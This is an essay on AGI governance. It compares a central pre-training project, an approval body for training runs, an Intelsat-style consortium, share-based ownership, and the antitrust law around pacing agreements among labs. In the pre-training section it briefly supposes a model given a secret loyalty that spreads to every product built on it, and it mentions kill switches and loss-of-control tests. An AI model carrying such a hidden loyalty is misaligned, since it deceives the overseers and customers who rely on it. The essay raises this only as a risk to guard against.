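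Aaron Scher objected to Forethought's definition because he thought regulation strict enough to stop companies racing would already be centralisation. Tom Davidson kept the narrower definition, but he expected the best versions of a world with several projects to include a gatekeeper for new training runs. Both would probably welcome such a gatekeeper if it worked, so the dispute is about whether its success counts in favour of one project or several.

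The answer depends on which danger matters more. Scher worries about how often anyone takes a risky step. If five companies each take an independent 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 23 per cent. A regulator who lets only two of them go ahead cuts this to 10 per cent, as closing the other three would. Davidson worries about one organisation having sole control of the technology, which is less likely under the regulator because all five companies keep their own models and experts. Anyone who uses Scher's argument to support a national project should therefore explain what government ownership would add to the power to veto risky steps.

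A veto can still concentrate power. Officials could define safety so that only companies friendly to the government pass. Fortune (2026) reported that in the early summer of 2026 the Trump administration restricted frontier models and released them selectively, with few rules and little transparency. Officials imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend its Fable model, and they made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The companies stayed separate, but officials had a large say in which of their products reached customers. A regulator that also controlled training would have even more power, so it matters a great deal whether the regulator must publish its reasons and whether companies can appeal.

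The four designs below divide the work differently.

| Design | What one body controls | What it leaves to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training project | Initial training and tests for catastrophic risks | Adapting and selling the models |
| Approval body | Permission for more capable training runs | Training, research and sales, within the permits |
| Intelsat for AGI | Frontier training in the member countries | The contract to build the models; smaller models |
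| Open Global Investment | With one company, AGI development; with several, only the safety rules | With one company, the trade in its shares; with several, development too |

### A project that only trains and tests

Forethought suggests a central project that does only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to give private companies access to models close to its best, and they would fine-tune these models and compete to sell them. In a fuller version, more than five companies would do this, and they would also test the models for particular uses. The project could not sell anything itself, so it could not charge monopoly prices or spend profits on lobbying. No other Western project could increase the computing power it used for pre-training, which would end the domestic race to scale up pre-training.

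The weakest point is that the project's permitted work would require it to train some models further, partly to make AI agents for its own research. It would therefore have the world's best AI research agents before outsiders had seen them. If someone gave one of its models a secret loyalty, every company that adapted the model might sell products with the same loyalty. Forethought has not seen a plan that adequately explains what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its limits once it had enormous power.

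Dividing the work at the end of pre-training is also awkward, because companies now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that follows. Companies that started from the same model could race each other at that stage and skimp on testing. The project could take over reinforcement learning too, but then the companies would have much less to compete on.

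### A regulator that approves training runs

Forethought's corresponding design for several projects is a central body that must approve the training of significantly more capable AI. A company would describe its planned training run, how it would protect the model's weights, and how its last model performed in tests. The body could then approve the run, set conditions, or refuse.

Amodei asked for something close to this in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A power to block finished models is weaker than a power to refuse training, because a thief could steal the weights before officials act, and the company's staff might already be using the model.

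The approval body's main weakness is speed. Suppose a company needs permission each time it doubles the effective computing power of its best model, which happens about every four months at recent growth rates. Five companies would submit about 15 applications a year. If automated research made progress nine times as fast, an application would arrive roughly every three days. Slightly more than half of the growth comes from better methods, which inspectors can't count the way they count chips. They would therefore have to rely on the companies to report when they had crossed the threshold.

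The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, compares fast AI development to a military campaign, which nobody can run by issuing regulations. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials stationed inside the company, or a board that monitors it continuously. These would speed up decisions, but officials who work beside a company's staff may start to adopt its views. A simpler remedy is to make refusal the default when the overseeing body can't keep up. That would slow everyone down, which may be right when AI is developing so fast, although companies and a government worried about China would press hard for exceptions.

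### An international consortium

Intelsat began in 1964 as an international consortium to run communications satellites. Its American member held a 61 per cent share under provisional rules, and the permanent rules of 1973 limited any member to 40 per cent of the votes. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed Intelsat in 2025 as a model for governing AGI. According to Forethought, the model is appealing because it treats AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project.

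Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The consortium would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would allocate votes according to investment.

| Who holds the shares | Share of the total | Can they vote? |
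|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | The draft is unclear |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major questions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company to hire, when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and what limits to put on the values it learns. The nine founders would hold 67 per cent of the votes between them. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares and no one outside the group agreed, the United States would need the support of all eight.

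However, shares owned by companies carry no votes. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on offer and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have exactly two-thirds of the votes by itself. The article's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, a safeguard that the draft treaty leaves out. Under that rule, the United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders, whatever the companies bought. This would do more to check American power than a few points of equity would.

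The plan would also use physical safeguards. It would put half the data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, let the leaders of every founding country operate kill switches, and give each founder part of the encrypted weights. The summary says that members would ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty lets a member use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model if the consortium approves and can check that the model isn't learning to automate AI research. The consortium, itself a developer, could therefore refuse permission to its competitors.

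Countries outside the consortium would receive some of the profits and could buy access to models if they obeyed the same limit and did not attack members. Members would refuse all AI-related trade with countries that did not meet these conditions. This gives outsiders a reason to accept the monopoly, but China might doubt that a consortium with an American majority would keep paying.

The design depends most on American consent. The United States might join to share costs, recruit foreign experts and secure supplies from the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines needed for advanced chips. Forethought admits that the US government plausibly wouldn't accept foreign kill switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. Even then, a president could seize the half of the chips on American soil. The allies' threats to withhold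 equipment would deter a president before AGI exists, but perhaps not afterwards.

The article's author has also become more hesitant about the whole idea since writing about it, partly because self-improving software may cause a smaller jump in capability than expected, and partly because ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment.

### Shares instead of a treaty

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model uses the stock market to spread control. One or more AGI companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including rivals of the United States, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. Laws, treaties and data centres abroad would make it harder for a government to seize the company. Governments could still regulate the company and stop development until it met safety standards.

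In the version with one company, the government might subsidise it, restrict its rivals' access to chips and waive antitrust law so that it could buy those rivals. The version with several companies needs none of these measures and is close to the present situation. Bostrom takes no position on which is better, so his model concerns ownership and is compatible with either one company or several.

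Bostrom argues that share ownership would also be fairer than nationalisation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the worldwide coefficient would be 0.96. Bostrom puts the figure for share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Rival powers that own part of a project would also have less reason to sabotage it.

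The comparison works for profits but not necessarily for control. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, in which the top class could go to founders and other key parties. If one share in a hundred belonged to the top class and the rest to the lowest, the owners of that 1 per cent would cast 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would ideally spread votes widely too, but founders have a reason to refuse, since they would lose control.

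The greatest weakness is that a government may break its promises to investors. Bostrom expects AGI companies to be more exposed to this than arms manufacturers, because they may make enormous profits, employ few people relative to their value and be blamed for lost jobs. But promises that hold too well could protect a dangerous company, whose shareholders might call a long safety shutdown expropriation and demand compensation. The model's great practical advantage is that it can start immediately, since stock markets and property law already exist.

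### When safety rules change the number of firms

An intervention in how AI projects are run can unintentionally change how many there are. Suppose an industry earns 100 a year and each project needs 20 a year to survive, so the industry can support five projects. If a safety rule costs each project another 5 a year, the industry can support only four.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that Amodei's proposals would have this effect, because only rich, established companies could meet the rules. Some bills try to avoid it by covering only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but startups say this doesn't spare them the cost, according to Lawfare.

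The cost of compliance looks minor for frontier projects. Spending $100 million a year on it would add less than 1 per cent to what Anthropic spends on computing for training, research and internal use. Most startups don't train frontier models, so losing some of them would hurt innovation and customers but wouldn't change the number of frontier projects. Delay is a greater threat to that number. A rule that held back every new model for several months might cause a project to fail if it relied on its next release to attract investors, while Google could wait.

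*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, rules about how companies develop models end up denying people direct use of the models and leaving them with a narrow, controlled service. Those who keep full access would then have far more power than everyone else. This objection doesn't apply to every conduct rule, since a duty to report incidents takes nobody's access away. But it does apply to an approval body, which can let five existing projects continue and still block a sixth.

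The number of AI projects also affects how they are run, because a merger would remove rivals who could check a project's claims. Campaigning for both outside scrutiny and a single project is therefore partly self-defeating, unless the law that creates the project also provides for well-informed critics.

### Joint limits on pace and antitrust law

Competition law creates a sharper conflict between the two approaches. It is meant to keep companies independent, which can prevent them from cooperating on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the frontier companies that working with competitors on safety would attract scrutiny from regulators. Anthropic had asked for guidance on what the law permits.

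Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed going much further. He warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom and called for slowing capability improvements so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Besides the outside evaluators and the international agreements, his plan included coordination among companies in democratic countries.

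The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how companies could coordinate. They might agree that a model with a certain dangerous ability must pass specific alignment tests before anyone develops it further. They could also limit the computing power used for training, or limit the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei accepted that some of this would need government mediation or antitrust waivers.

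American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification, and an agreement to limit output is the standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category. Even if it didn't, safety might not be an acceptable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence from an engineers' association, which had argued that price competition between engineers would endanger the public.

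Felstead discusses a scheme in which a company stops work on a model that fails a safety test and its competitors pause similar work. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange this.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low | Others may not follow |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Medium | One company's failed test still stops another's work |
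| The companies sign a formal agreement | High | The terms that make it work also prove that they agreed |

A promise by federal officials not to sue wouldn't remove the risk, because state attorneys general could still bring cases and private plaintiffs could sue for triple damages. The waiver Amodei wanted would also cover only US law, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one.

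Altman supported a slower pace but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to The Times of Israel. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who had objected to a few labs setting everyone's limits, also opposed letting commercially aligned companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should police itself. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its head asked everyone to slow down.

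Amodei's motives don't settle whether a slower pace would help. The objection about who writes the rules is stronger. Under a waiver, separately owned projects would decide their speed together and could set limits that suited themselves. They would also learn how close their rivals were. If the agreement then collapsed, the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests that this knowledge could make them more reckless.

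If Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, Felstead explains, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, since it covers those that won't cooperate. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include risk assessment, auditing and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

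Trump is the immediate obstacle. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that a domestic slowdown is not enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If he is right about how long this would take, no arrangement of western projects can provide that much time. Merging the companies, licensing them or letting them coordinate would then be useful mainly if it made an agreement with China easier to reach and verify.

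### What can wait and what cannot

Technical work on how projects are run can begin before anyone knows how many there will be, and Forethought favours it because it is useful either way. Decisions about the number of projects are harder to time, because several companies can merge later, but nobody can fully divide a merged project once its staff have all seen the same weights and methods.

This gives people who favour a merger a reason to wait. Suppose a president thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a merger is right. By the two pessimists' numbers in "Comparing the two by expected value", a merger gains 0.335 if it is right and loses 0.37 if it is wrong. Merging now has an expected gain of about 0.12. If he waits until he knows the answer and merges only if it is right, the expected gain is about 0.23, provided a merger is still possible by then. Waiting is therefore better unless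 the chance of losing the opportunity to merge is above 47 per cent.

The calculation holds only if the answer becomes clear with time and nothing terrible happens meanwhile. Both conditions are doubtful, since evidence about alignment may stay ambiguous until the danger is close. Waiting also makes little sense for measures that work only before one company pulls far ahead, such as an obligation to share weights.

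Conduct rules can also be hard to undo. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* argues that limits on model development may prove permanent, and an approval body would soon have staff and client companies with an interest in keeping it. An expiry date helps only if it comes soon enough. The Intelsat plan would replace its provisional treaty by 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first. If AI made research nine times as fast, those five years would contain 45 years of progress at the old pace, and whoever controlled the consortium might by then be impossible to remove.

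The case for preparing designs in advance is that a government may suddenly want one. Forethought is more confident that an international project is worth planning in detail than that it would be desirable, since some event could change political opinion quickly. Officials who have a few weeks to respond to a disaster will probably use whatever plan is ready. The July letter about slowing AI that Fortune covered made a similar argument about the pace of development. It said the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow frontier AI deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

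A prepared design can also do harm, because politicians may adopt the monopoly and drop the safeguards. Designers can reduce this danger by tying each safeguard to something the government needs, which makes it much harder to ignore than a list of good practices. For example, if the Netherlands supplied chipmaking machines only to a project whose founders all had kill switches, Washington could not remove the switches without risking its supply of machines.

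Some structural choices have to be made early because they limit how a company can be run later. Shareholders can demand caution only if their shares carry votes, and companies settle most voting rights before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic has already settled them in its founders' favour. OpenAI has postponed its share sale while it works on safety, according to The Times of Israel, so its investors and regulators still have time to ask for a different arrangement.
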